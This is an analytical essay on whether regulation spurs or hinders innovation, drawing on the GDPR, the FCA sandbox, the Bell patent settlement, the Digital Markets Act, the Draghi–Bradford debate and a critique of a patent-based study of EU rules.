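The strong version of the Porter hypothesis implies that firms overlook ways to make money until a regulator intervenes. If a firm is already making as much profit as it can, a new restriction cannot increase it. Supporters reply that managers put off disruptive changes, even profitable ones, as Cao and Kretschmer argued in their study of American financial firms and the GDPR.

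Cohen and Tubb (2018) collected more than 2,000 estimates, from 103 publications, of how environmental regulation affects productivity or competitiveness. The estimates differed widely in size and statistical significance, and some were positive while others were negative, so both sides can cite many studies.

*Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026) studied 48 countries from 1995 to 2021 and found that environmental taxes raised productivity and R&D in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. Countries may raise these taxes because their economies are doing well, so the study used past carbon emissions to isolate the taxes' effect. This works only if past emissions affect productivity through taxes alone, which is doubtful because emissions also depend on which industries a country has and how fast they are growing.

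Some of the evidence cited for the strong version supports only the weak one. Meyers and de Streel cite the 58-paper meta-analysis in favour of the strong version, but that study measured green innovation, not whether the innovation offset the cost of the rules.

### The market for privacy tools

Few researchers have tested the Porter hypothesis on digital rules. The clearest case of a digital rule creating new products is the software companies bought to comply with the GDPR. This software records what personal data a company holds, why it may use the data and who has access, and helps the company answer people's requests to see or delete their data. Martin and von Grafenstein report that many start-ups entered this market from the mid-2010s, largely because of the GDPR, and that several reached valuations of over $1 billion.

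American companies came to dominate the market. The GDPR also created demand in North America, where many companies had to follow it or chose to. European vendors had less venture capital and a smaller home market, which was divided between countries. Meyers and de Streel add that American labour law makes it cheaper to lay off staff if a risky product fails, so companies there can hire more freely to develop such products.

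These sales show that the GDPR led to new products, as the weak version predicts, but they are a poor measure of the regulation's benefit. A company that pays €50,000 a year for compliance software adds €50,000 to the vendor's revenue and to its own costs. The company gains overall only if the software saves it money elsewhere or helps it use its data better.

Another group of tools could do more for innovation by letting companies analyse data they are not allowed to see or share. Some compute on encrypted data, while others generate synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that resemble real ones. Martin and von Grafenstein found that, despite technical progress, only synthetic data has had much commercial success.

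The GDPR was also supposed to encourage innovation by increasing trust and by letting people move their data to a new provider. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical study of whether the law increased trust, and that study found no such effect. In two interview studies, people valued having their data stored in Europe, but it's unclear whether that makes them more willing to try new products. People seldom use the right to move their data, so it has probably had little effect on competition so far.

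### Britain's financial sandbox

A regulator can also help companies without relaxing the law for everyone. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox, in which selected firms test new financial products on a limited number of customers under the regulator's supervision. A test typically lasts about six months. The firm learns what the regulator will require, and investors know that the regulator has looked at the product.

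*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the UK's regulatory sandbox for financial firms, relative to firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by about half.

The main difficulty is selection, because the regulator chose firms that had a genuinely new product and were ready to test it, and investors might have backed those firms anyway. To reduce this problem, Cornelli and colleagues compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that the regulator accepted in later groups, so all of them had passed the same selection. They also compared participants with similar firms that never entered, and the results held in both comparisons.

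Timing could still bias the estimate, because a firm may apply to the sandbox just when it's ready to look for investors. But 15% is far more believable than the 6.6-fold difference that Abiri cites, which doesn't account for selection. Even if the sandbox caused the whole increase, total investment may have risen by less, because some of the money might otherwise have gone to firms outside the scheme.

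### Money for safety work at AI companies

Regulation can also change how a company divides its budget. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 on people who build AI systems. More than 120 of these studies reported that companies gave work on fairness, safety and transparency lower priority than other AI development. Teams lacked staff and time, and managers resisted anything that would delay a launch.

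Employees who wanted more resources for this work often pointed to regulation, because it let them present the work as a condition of doing business rather than an optional ethical project. The argument was especially effective at companies with established legal departments. It also worked for laws that were expected but not yet passed, and some companies wrote policies and created specialist jobs before regulators could enforce anything.

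Deng and colleagues cite only about a dozen of the 161 studies on this point. Most of the reviewed studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 people, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show that employees find the argument useful, but not how much money it brings in or what the company would otherwise have done with that money. Most of the research also predates the widespread use of generative AI or does not deal with it. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry from the inside, but their employer has an interest in the subject.

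Spending more does not guarantee safer products. In finance, healthcare and human resources, some companies included fairness tests in their formal requirements but rarely assigned anyone qualified to run them. Deng and colleagues warn that rules requiring mainly documentation encourage such symbolic compliance.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why companies might spend too little on safety without a rule. In the model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer's safety training benefits every agency, but the developer can't recover that benefit's full value through its fees, so it may invest too little.

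In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one also reduces profits, which could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy considers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks, and does not estimate where a standard becomes too strict. In an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard could lower investment in safety, so the prediction depends on the model's assumptions about costs and competition.

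### Opening Bell's patents

Competition rules can increase innovation by giving other firms access to something a dominant company controls. The best-studied example is a 1956 settlement between the American government and the Bell System, the telephone monopoly whose laboratories had invented the transistor. The government had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. Bell kept its monopoly but had to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents to American companies free of charge.

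Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). Inventors usually cite the earlier patents they build on, so the researchers compared citations of Bell's patents with citations of other patents from the same year and field that inventors had previously cited equally often. In the first five years, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the control group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

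Opening Bell's patents increased innovation only where companies could also reach customers. All of the increase was in industries other than telecommunications. Bell still made its own telephone equipment and was also the main customer for it, so a competitor with free access to the patents had almost nobody to sell to.

### What the Digital Markets Act has changed so far

The DMA is meant to open up both technology and access to customers. Most of the evidence so far measures how people and companies have used that access, not how much they have invented.

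Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has required Apple to show iPhone users in the EU a list of browsers to choose from. Reuters reported that the number of EU users of Aloha, a small browser from Cyprus, rose 250% that month, though such a large increase is easier to reach from a small base. Switching to an existing browser isn't innovation, but it could lead to innovation later if more users bring in more money for development. The DMA also lets competitors use their own browser engines (the software that displays web pages) on iPhones instead of Apple's. That could allow new features, but by the end of 2025 no major browser had released an iPhone version without Apple's engine.

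The law also requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other services that ask for it. In November 2025 Meta announced the first two, the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, two established privacy-focused competitors, had declined to connect, and the requirement does little for innovation if the strongest potential entrants don't want access.

The most detailed figures on app stores come from a 2025 study that Apple commissioned from the consultancy Analysis Group. After the DMA led Apple to offer lower commissions, developers who paid them kept or raised their prices for about nine products in ten. Apple presented this as evidence that consumers had not benefited. For innovation, it matters more whether developers spent the savings on new apps, which price data can't show.

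Access to the iPhone's payment chip allowed the Norwegian company Vipps to launch a tap-to-pay rival to Apple Pay in December 2024. But Apple had opened the chip to settle a separate EU competition case, so the DMA was not the direct cause. Meyers and de Streel note that many of the companies that have gained most from the DMA are American.

### The case against forced access

A company may invest less if it expects to have to share the results. Suppose a new feature costs €100 million to develop and has a one in four chance of success. If success is worth €500 million to a company that keeps the feature to itself, the expected return is €125 million, so the company goes ahead. If it has to share the feature with rivals and success is worth only €350 million, the expected return falls to €87.5 million, so the company drops the project and its rivals don't get the feature either.

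Access rules don't discourage every project. If exclusive success were worth €800 million and shared success €500 million, the company would still invest, and other firms could build on the result. Meyers and de Streel similarly argue that strong property rights generally encourage invention, but when those rights give a dominant company a larger reward than it needed to justify investing, the loss to later inventors can exceed the benefit.

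The Bell settlement is weak evidence on whether mandatory sharing discourages investment. The patents it made free covered research Bell had already done. Bell could charge a reasonable fee for later patents, and its telephone monopoly continued to pay for its laboratories. The DMA is a harder test because it also applies to features that companies have not yet developed. Apple's decision to withhold iPhone Mirroring from the EU suggests that a company may delay a feature it would have to share, but Apple had already developed that feature for other markets. Nobody has yet measured whether the DMA has reduced large platforms' investment in new features.

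### When rules help

Meyers and de Streel propose several conditions under which a rule is likely to increase innovation. Four of them bear directly on these cases.

A rule can increase innovation only if it corrects a market failure, meaning a specific reason why companies on their own innovate too little. Otherwise, it just moves money from productive work to compliance. Pollution is a market failure because the polluter does not pay for the harm. Bell's control of its market was another. Companies may also be unable to agree on a standard. In the 1990s the EU required mobile networks to use one standard, GSM, while the United States let several compete. Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped develop GSM, became world leaders.

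The Bell case shows that lawmakers also have to correct the failure. The settlement left Bell's monopoly in place, and telephone innovation did not increase. The GDPR addresses a real problem, since people can't easily see what companies do with their data. But that problem was not holding back innovation, so solving it gave companies less reason to invent.

An alternative technology must also exist or be within reach, or the rule only makes the old technology more expensive. The GDPR is consistent with this, since tools for analysing protected data were not ready for wide use and many companies seem to have responded by using less data. In the carbon market, however, electricity companies could cut emissions without inventing anything because they could easily switch to gas. An alternative that still needs work may therefore lead to more innovation than one that companies can simply buy.

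Meyers and de Streel also want companies to be free to choose how they comply. The EU requires phones and other devices to use the same USB-C charging port. Critics feared that this would hold back better designs, although no better standard has yet appeared elsewhere. The GDPR gives companies a good deal of freedom because it sets out principles instead of detailed instructions. Yet about 80% of German companies consider legal uncertainty a major problem, and Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the principles have led to "paralysis more than flexibility". AI developers in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also complained that rules were too abstract to apply. Freedom seems to help only when companies can find out whether their chosen method is acceptable, which the British sandbox lets them do.

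Finally, companies need time to adapt, but not so much that they spend it lobbying. The evidence for this condition is the thinnest. German companies had two years to prepare for the GDPR, and most had not fully implemented it six years after it began to apply, so time alone was not enough. Meyers and de Streel blame the long transition to the EU's ban on new combustion-engine cars for encouraging manufacturers to cheat on emissions tests instead of innovating, but the Volkswagen scandal they cite broke in 2015, eight years before the EU adopted the ban. The cheating is better evidence that companies may evade a demanding limit when regulators test compliance badly. The Bell settlement needed no transition because it let other companies use Bell's patents without requiring them to change anything.

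## Whether regulation explains Europe's technology gap with the United States

Europe has strict digital laws and few large technology companies, and opponents of regulation often blame the laws for the shortage. In early 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, cites Europe as a "cautionary tale" in an argument against American regulation.

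### The Draghi report

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the most influential official statement of this argument in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. Output per hour worked in the EU rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell below 80%. Draghi attributes most of that fall to digital technology. Outside the technology sector, productivity grew about as fast in the EU as in the United States between 2000 and 2019.

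Draghi counts about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Many of the laws dictate how companies must behave to guard against possible harm. National authorities often add requirements, a practice known as gold-plating, so a company that complies in one country may face extra requirements in another. Limits on storing and processing data raise costs and make it harder to build large datasets for training AI. Draghi concludes that only larger companies, which are often not European, can afford to comply.

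The 270 regulators amount to about ten per member state. Draghi's figures measure the amount of regulation, but he does not estimate how many products or companies Europe has lost because of it.

He also gives several causes that have little to do with digital law. Europe's biggest spenders on research are still car makers, as they were twenty years ago, while in America software and internet companies have overtaken car and drug makers. EU companies spent about €270 billion less on research and innovation than American ones in 2021. Draghi told the European Parliament that this was largely due to Europe's "static industrial structure". European universities and research institutes commercialise only about a third of their patented inventions. EU venture funds raise 5% of the world's venture capital, and American funds raise 52%. Skills shortages and expensive energy add to the problem.

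Critics of regulation sometimes cite Draghi's figures without his explanation. In a passage on regulatory burdens, EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025) includes his finding that 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 reached a value of $1 billion, and that 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi links these moves to American venture capital and to the ease of growing in one large market.

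A year after his report, Draghi called for a delay to the last phase of the AI Act and said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones, as PYMNTS reported. The figure matches a disputed estimate that Demirer and colleagues made from cloud-computing bills. That estimate implied that production costs rose by less than 1%.

### Bradford's reply

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes the link between digital rules and Europe's weakness in technology. She first notes that Europe regulated the digital economy only lightly before 2010, yet produced no equivalent of Google, founded in 1998, or Facebook, founded in 2004, in those years. Its 1995 data protection law was weaker than the GDPR, and a law from 2000 protected platforms from liability much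 as American law did.

Bradford also argues that the EU's rules mainly target large American companies, and that these companies have kept innovating. She adds that without the GDPR or the AI Act, Europe would probably have had up to 27 different national laws, which small companies would have found harder to follow than one EU law.

She then offers four other explanations for the gap.

First, Europe is still not a single market for digital services. Amazon could start by selling English-language books to the whole United States, while a European bookseller faced a different language and tax system in each country. A co-founder of Billetto, a Danish ticketing company, said its home market was only half the size of London. In 2015, only 4% of the digital services that people in the EU used came from a seller in another member state.

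Funding is also scarcer in Europe. Start-ups there can often raise their first funds at home but struggle to raise the large sums they need later. American pension funds and universities have invested heavily in venture capital since the 1970s, whereas European pension funds face tighter limits and few European universities have large endowments. The American government has also paid for basic technology through its defence research agency, DARPA, which funded the forerunner of the internet.

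Bradford's third explanation is bankruptcy law. A founder who borrows personally to start a company and fails can usually escape the debts sooner in the United States than in Europe. The last explanation is immigration. A 2018 study found that 55% of American start-ups worth at least $1 billion had an immigrant founder. The EU has no single visa that lets skilled workers move freely among its member states. EU start-ups also give employees about half as large a share of the company as American ones do.

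Bradford accepts that digital rules sometimes impede innovation, that her list of factors is incomplete, and that each factor's contribution is hard to measure.

### How well the reply holds up

Tal Zarsky, whose earlier work Bradford criticises, reviewed her article for the online journal Jotwell. He called her points about timing, the purpose of EU law and its American targets insightful but wrote that each "can be countered". He also expects the GDPR's limits on data to significantly affect AI development in Europe.

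The timing argument depends on how strict European law was before 2010. In 2015 Zarsky argued that if the whole world had been strictly subject to the 1995 data protection law, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon". Another law professor, Anupam Chander, credits Silicon Valley's rise partly to American limits on platforms' liability and considers the European rules of the time less welcoming. Meyers and de Streel describe Europe's protection for platforms as similar to America's but more conditional. If these differences mattered, law contributed to the gap from the start. Either way, the dates show only that the GDPR did not create the gap, and it could still have widened the gap after 2018.

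The survival of American giants under EU rules is weak evidence too, because fixed compliance costs weigh mostly on small firms.

Bradford's alternative explanations have some of the same problems as the claim she rejects. She cites an OECD study in which the personal cost of business failure was lowest in the United States, Canada and Turkey, and among the highest in Sweden. Yet Sweden produced Spotify, one of Europe's few global internet companies, and Turkey has no equivalent of Silicon Valley. Some of the research she cites also finds that lenient bankruptcy law can discourage new firms. Europe's lower level of venture capital may be partly a result of the gap. Draghi argues that European start-ups seek less of it because a fragmented market gives them less room to grow.

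Much of the disagreement between Bradford and Draghi is about what counts as regulation. Bradford does not count bankruptcy, pension, immigration and tax laws as digital regulation. Draghi includes differences between national rules in the regulatory burden, whereas Bradford treats them as market fragmentation. Both would harmonise those rules, but they disagree over whether Europe should also loosen the EU's own digital laws. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) warned that simplifying the digital laws might not be enough to increase innovation.

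### Patents before and after three EU policies

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) tried to answer the question with data on 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They selected the patents closest to the GDPR, the AI Act and the Green Deal (the climate programme the European Commission announced in December 2019). For each of the three, they compared the average number of applications per year before and after it.

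| Policy and type of patent | Years compared | EU | United States | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: computer security and encryption | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% |
| AI Act: core AI methods | 2016–20 and 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |

Tomić and Dragičević stress that European patents never fell and that the EU outperformed the United States in two cases out of three. But EU patents grew more slowly than those in the rest of the world in all three. The absence of a fall is also weak evidence that the laws did no harm, because these fields were growing everywhere and a law could halve a field's growth without making it shrink.

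Counting security patents causes a deeper problem, because it covers an industry that the GDPR should help and leaves out those it might harm. The law restricts companies that use personal data, such as advertisers and app developers, but gives them a reason to buy better security. Similarly, nobody expects a climate programme to reduce clean-energy inventions. Growth in these fields fits the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, but it cannot show that innovation elsewhere was unharmed.

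The AI Act result comes from a single year, 2021, and the European Commission proposed the law only that April, so many of the inventions in that year's patent applications must have come before the proposal. Tomić and Dragičević suggest that inventors were responding to years of EU statements about AI, and they found that patents rose along with a running total of EU policy documents on AI. But a running total can only go up, and AI patents were rising worldwide, so the two would have risen together even if no inventor had read the documents.

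Tomić and Dragičević could not separate the effects of the EU's AI and climate rules from those of its subsidies, because spending on industrial policy rose closely in step with the new rules (the correlation was above 0.95). The GDPR came without a subsidy programme, so they regard it as their cleanest test of regulation alone, and it is the case in which Europe did worst.

### The quality filter

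That result reverses when they count only patents they call high-quality. Among these, security and encryption patents rose 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States. They conclude that the GDPR discouraged minor filings while valuable invention increased.

The filter keeps patents whose applicants come from more than one country or whose inventors come from at least three. It therefore selects for international cooperation, which is only loosely related to quality. A joint application from a French and a German company passes, while one from a Californian and a Texan company does not. If European companies collaborated more across borders, perhaps because EU research grants often require it, their number of "high-quality" patents would rise even if the inventions were no better.

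Tomić and Dragičević liken the filter to a count of triadic patents, which protect the same invention in Europe, the United States and Japan. Such a count would be more convincing, because a company usually pays for protection on three continents only if it expects the invention to be valuable. Counting how often later inventors cite each patent would be another check.

### How the decomposition works

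The paper's most quotable result is that regulation explains about 2% of the gap between European and American spending on R&D. The figure comes from a decomposition, a method that economists developed to study wage gaps. Tomić and Dragičević first used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how R&D spending, as a percentage of GDP, varies with six national characteristics. Each characteristic's share of the gap is then, in simplified form,

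share = b × (US value − EU value) ÷ (US R&D − EU R&D)

Here b is the difference in R&D associated with a one-unit difference in the characteristic. Suppose the United States spends 3.4% of GDP on R&D and the EU spends 2.2%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. If each extra 0.1% of GDP in venture capital is associated with 0.2 points more R&D, and the United States has 0.3% of GDP more venture capital than the EU, then venture capital accounts for 0.6 points, or half the gap.

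| Characteristic | Share of the R&D gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Size of high-tech industry | 48% |
| Public spending on R&D | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% (range −4.0% to 9.7%) |

The shares add up to about 155%, so they can't be read as parts of a whole. Tomić and Dragičević attribute the excess to overlap between the characteristics. High-tech industry attracts venture capital, for example, which in turn builds more high-tech industry. If economists estimate the two shares separately, they can attribute the same 0.6 points of R&D to both. Estimating all the shares together avoids this double counting, but the total can still exceed 100% if something outside the list narrows the gap. A total of 155% would then mean that the six characteristics predict a gap about 55% larger than the real one, and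 that unmeasured advantages keep European R&D higher than predicted.

### Problems with the 2% figure

The measure of regulation is the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers areas such as state ownership, business licences and barriers to competition across the economy. It was not designed to measure the burden of the GDPR or the AI Act. The GDPR also began to apply in every EU country at once, so comparing R&D across member states would show little about its effect, even with a better index.

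The sign of the result is also odd. In the paper's estimates, stricter regulation is associated with very slightly more R&D, although the link is not statistically significant. With that estimate, regulation can explain a positive share of America's lead under the formula only if the index rates the United States as more strictly regulated than the EU. Yet Tomić and Dragičević write elsewhere in the paper that the EU has more regulation. So the 1.7% does not measure how much stricter regulation in the EU holds back research there.

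Regulation could also affect R&D through the other characteristics. If a privacy law drives away investors, as studies of venture deals after the GDPR suggest, the decomposition counts the lost R&D under venture capital. The 2% would cover only the effects of regulation that do not occur through investment, industry or market integration.

The large shares are also open to question. Total R&D includes public R&D, so public spending is part of what it is used to explain. Draghi reports that governments in the EU and the United States spend a similar share of GDP on research and innovation, so differences in public spending should explain hardly any of the gap, rather than a third of it.

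### What the R&D figures show

Tomić and Dragičević also compared total R&D before and after each policy, and report that none slowed European R&D. As a share of GDP it did rise each time, but American R&D rose about twice as fast:

| Years compared | EU | United States | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +10.5% | +22.8% | 0.80 points | 1.22 points |
| Green Deal: 2016–18 and 2020–22 | +9.6% | +21.7% | 0.85 points | 1.28 points |
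| AI Act: 2018–20 and 2021–23 | +4.4% | +10.5% | 1.08 points | 1.33 points |

They describe the gap as widening steadily from 0.82 points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, with no acceleration when a policy began. But in their own figures the gap averaged 0.80 points in 2015–17, so nearly all of the widening came afterwards. The R&D figures neither show nor rule out that the GDPR contributed, because American technology companies were sharply increasing their research budgets in the same years.

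Data on digital services alone support Tomić and Dragičević better. European business R&D in that industry stayed at 15% to 18% of the American level from 2010 to 2022, with no visible break in 2018, when the GDPR took effect. The GDPR should affect this industry most, so the figure is good evidence against a collapse. It doesn't rule out a modest loss, since Europe's relative position could fall by a sixth, from 18% to 15%, and stay within that range.

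Their synthetic control for the GDPR, a mix of 70% United States and 30% Japan, suggests that the law did harm. The EU's share of security and encryption patents ended up 4.6 percentage points lower than the mix implied. In placebo tests on the 11 comparison countries, the EU's result ranked third of 12, so a gap that extreme would arise by luck about a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). Even first place would have given p = 0.08, so the test could not have reached the usual 5% threshold however much harm the law did. The AI Act result was also not statistically significant, and no mix of countries matched Europe's record in climate technology well enough to test the Green Deal.

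### Have Europe's inventors left?

Draghi and others worry that Europe trains researchers who then work for American companies. Tomić and Dragičević answer that in AI the flow runs the other way. Each year from 2018 to 2022, AI patents with US inventors and an EU owner outnumbered those with EU inventors and a US owner by between 22 and 47.

Patent records list where inventors live, not where they grew up or studied. A French researcher who moves to California and invents something for Google counts as an American inventor working for an American company, so this comparison misses people who have emigrated. It mostly measures companies that own research done abroad, such as a German manufacturer with a laboratory in Boston. Even by that measure, Europe's advantage is shrinking, because patents with European inventors and American owners rose from about 34 in 2018 to 77 in 2022.

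### What a country comparison can show about one law

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act created Europe's technology gap with the United States. European digital R&D was already less than a fifth of the American level in 2010, eight years before the GDPR applied and more than a decade before the AI Act. Repealing both laws would not by itself give Europe a technology industry as large as America's.

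The comparison cannot show that either law is harmless. If European digital R&D were 16% of the American level and a law reduced it by 5%, the ratio would fall to 15.2%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. To detect a loss of that size, researchers need to compare companies that a law affects strongly with similar companies that it affects little, as the better studies of venture deals do.

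Lawmakers also cannot judge whether to change a law from its share of the gap alone. A rule that accounts for 2% of the gap may still be worth amending if the amendment is easy and sacrifices little protection. Integrating Europe's capital markets could do far more good, but progress has been slow since the EU took it up in 2015. The causes also interact. An EU privacy law costs a start-up more if national authorities interpret it differently, so agreeing on an interpretation would reduce that cost without changing the law.
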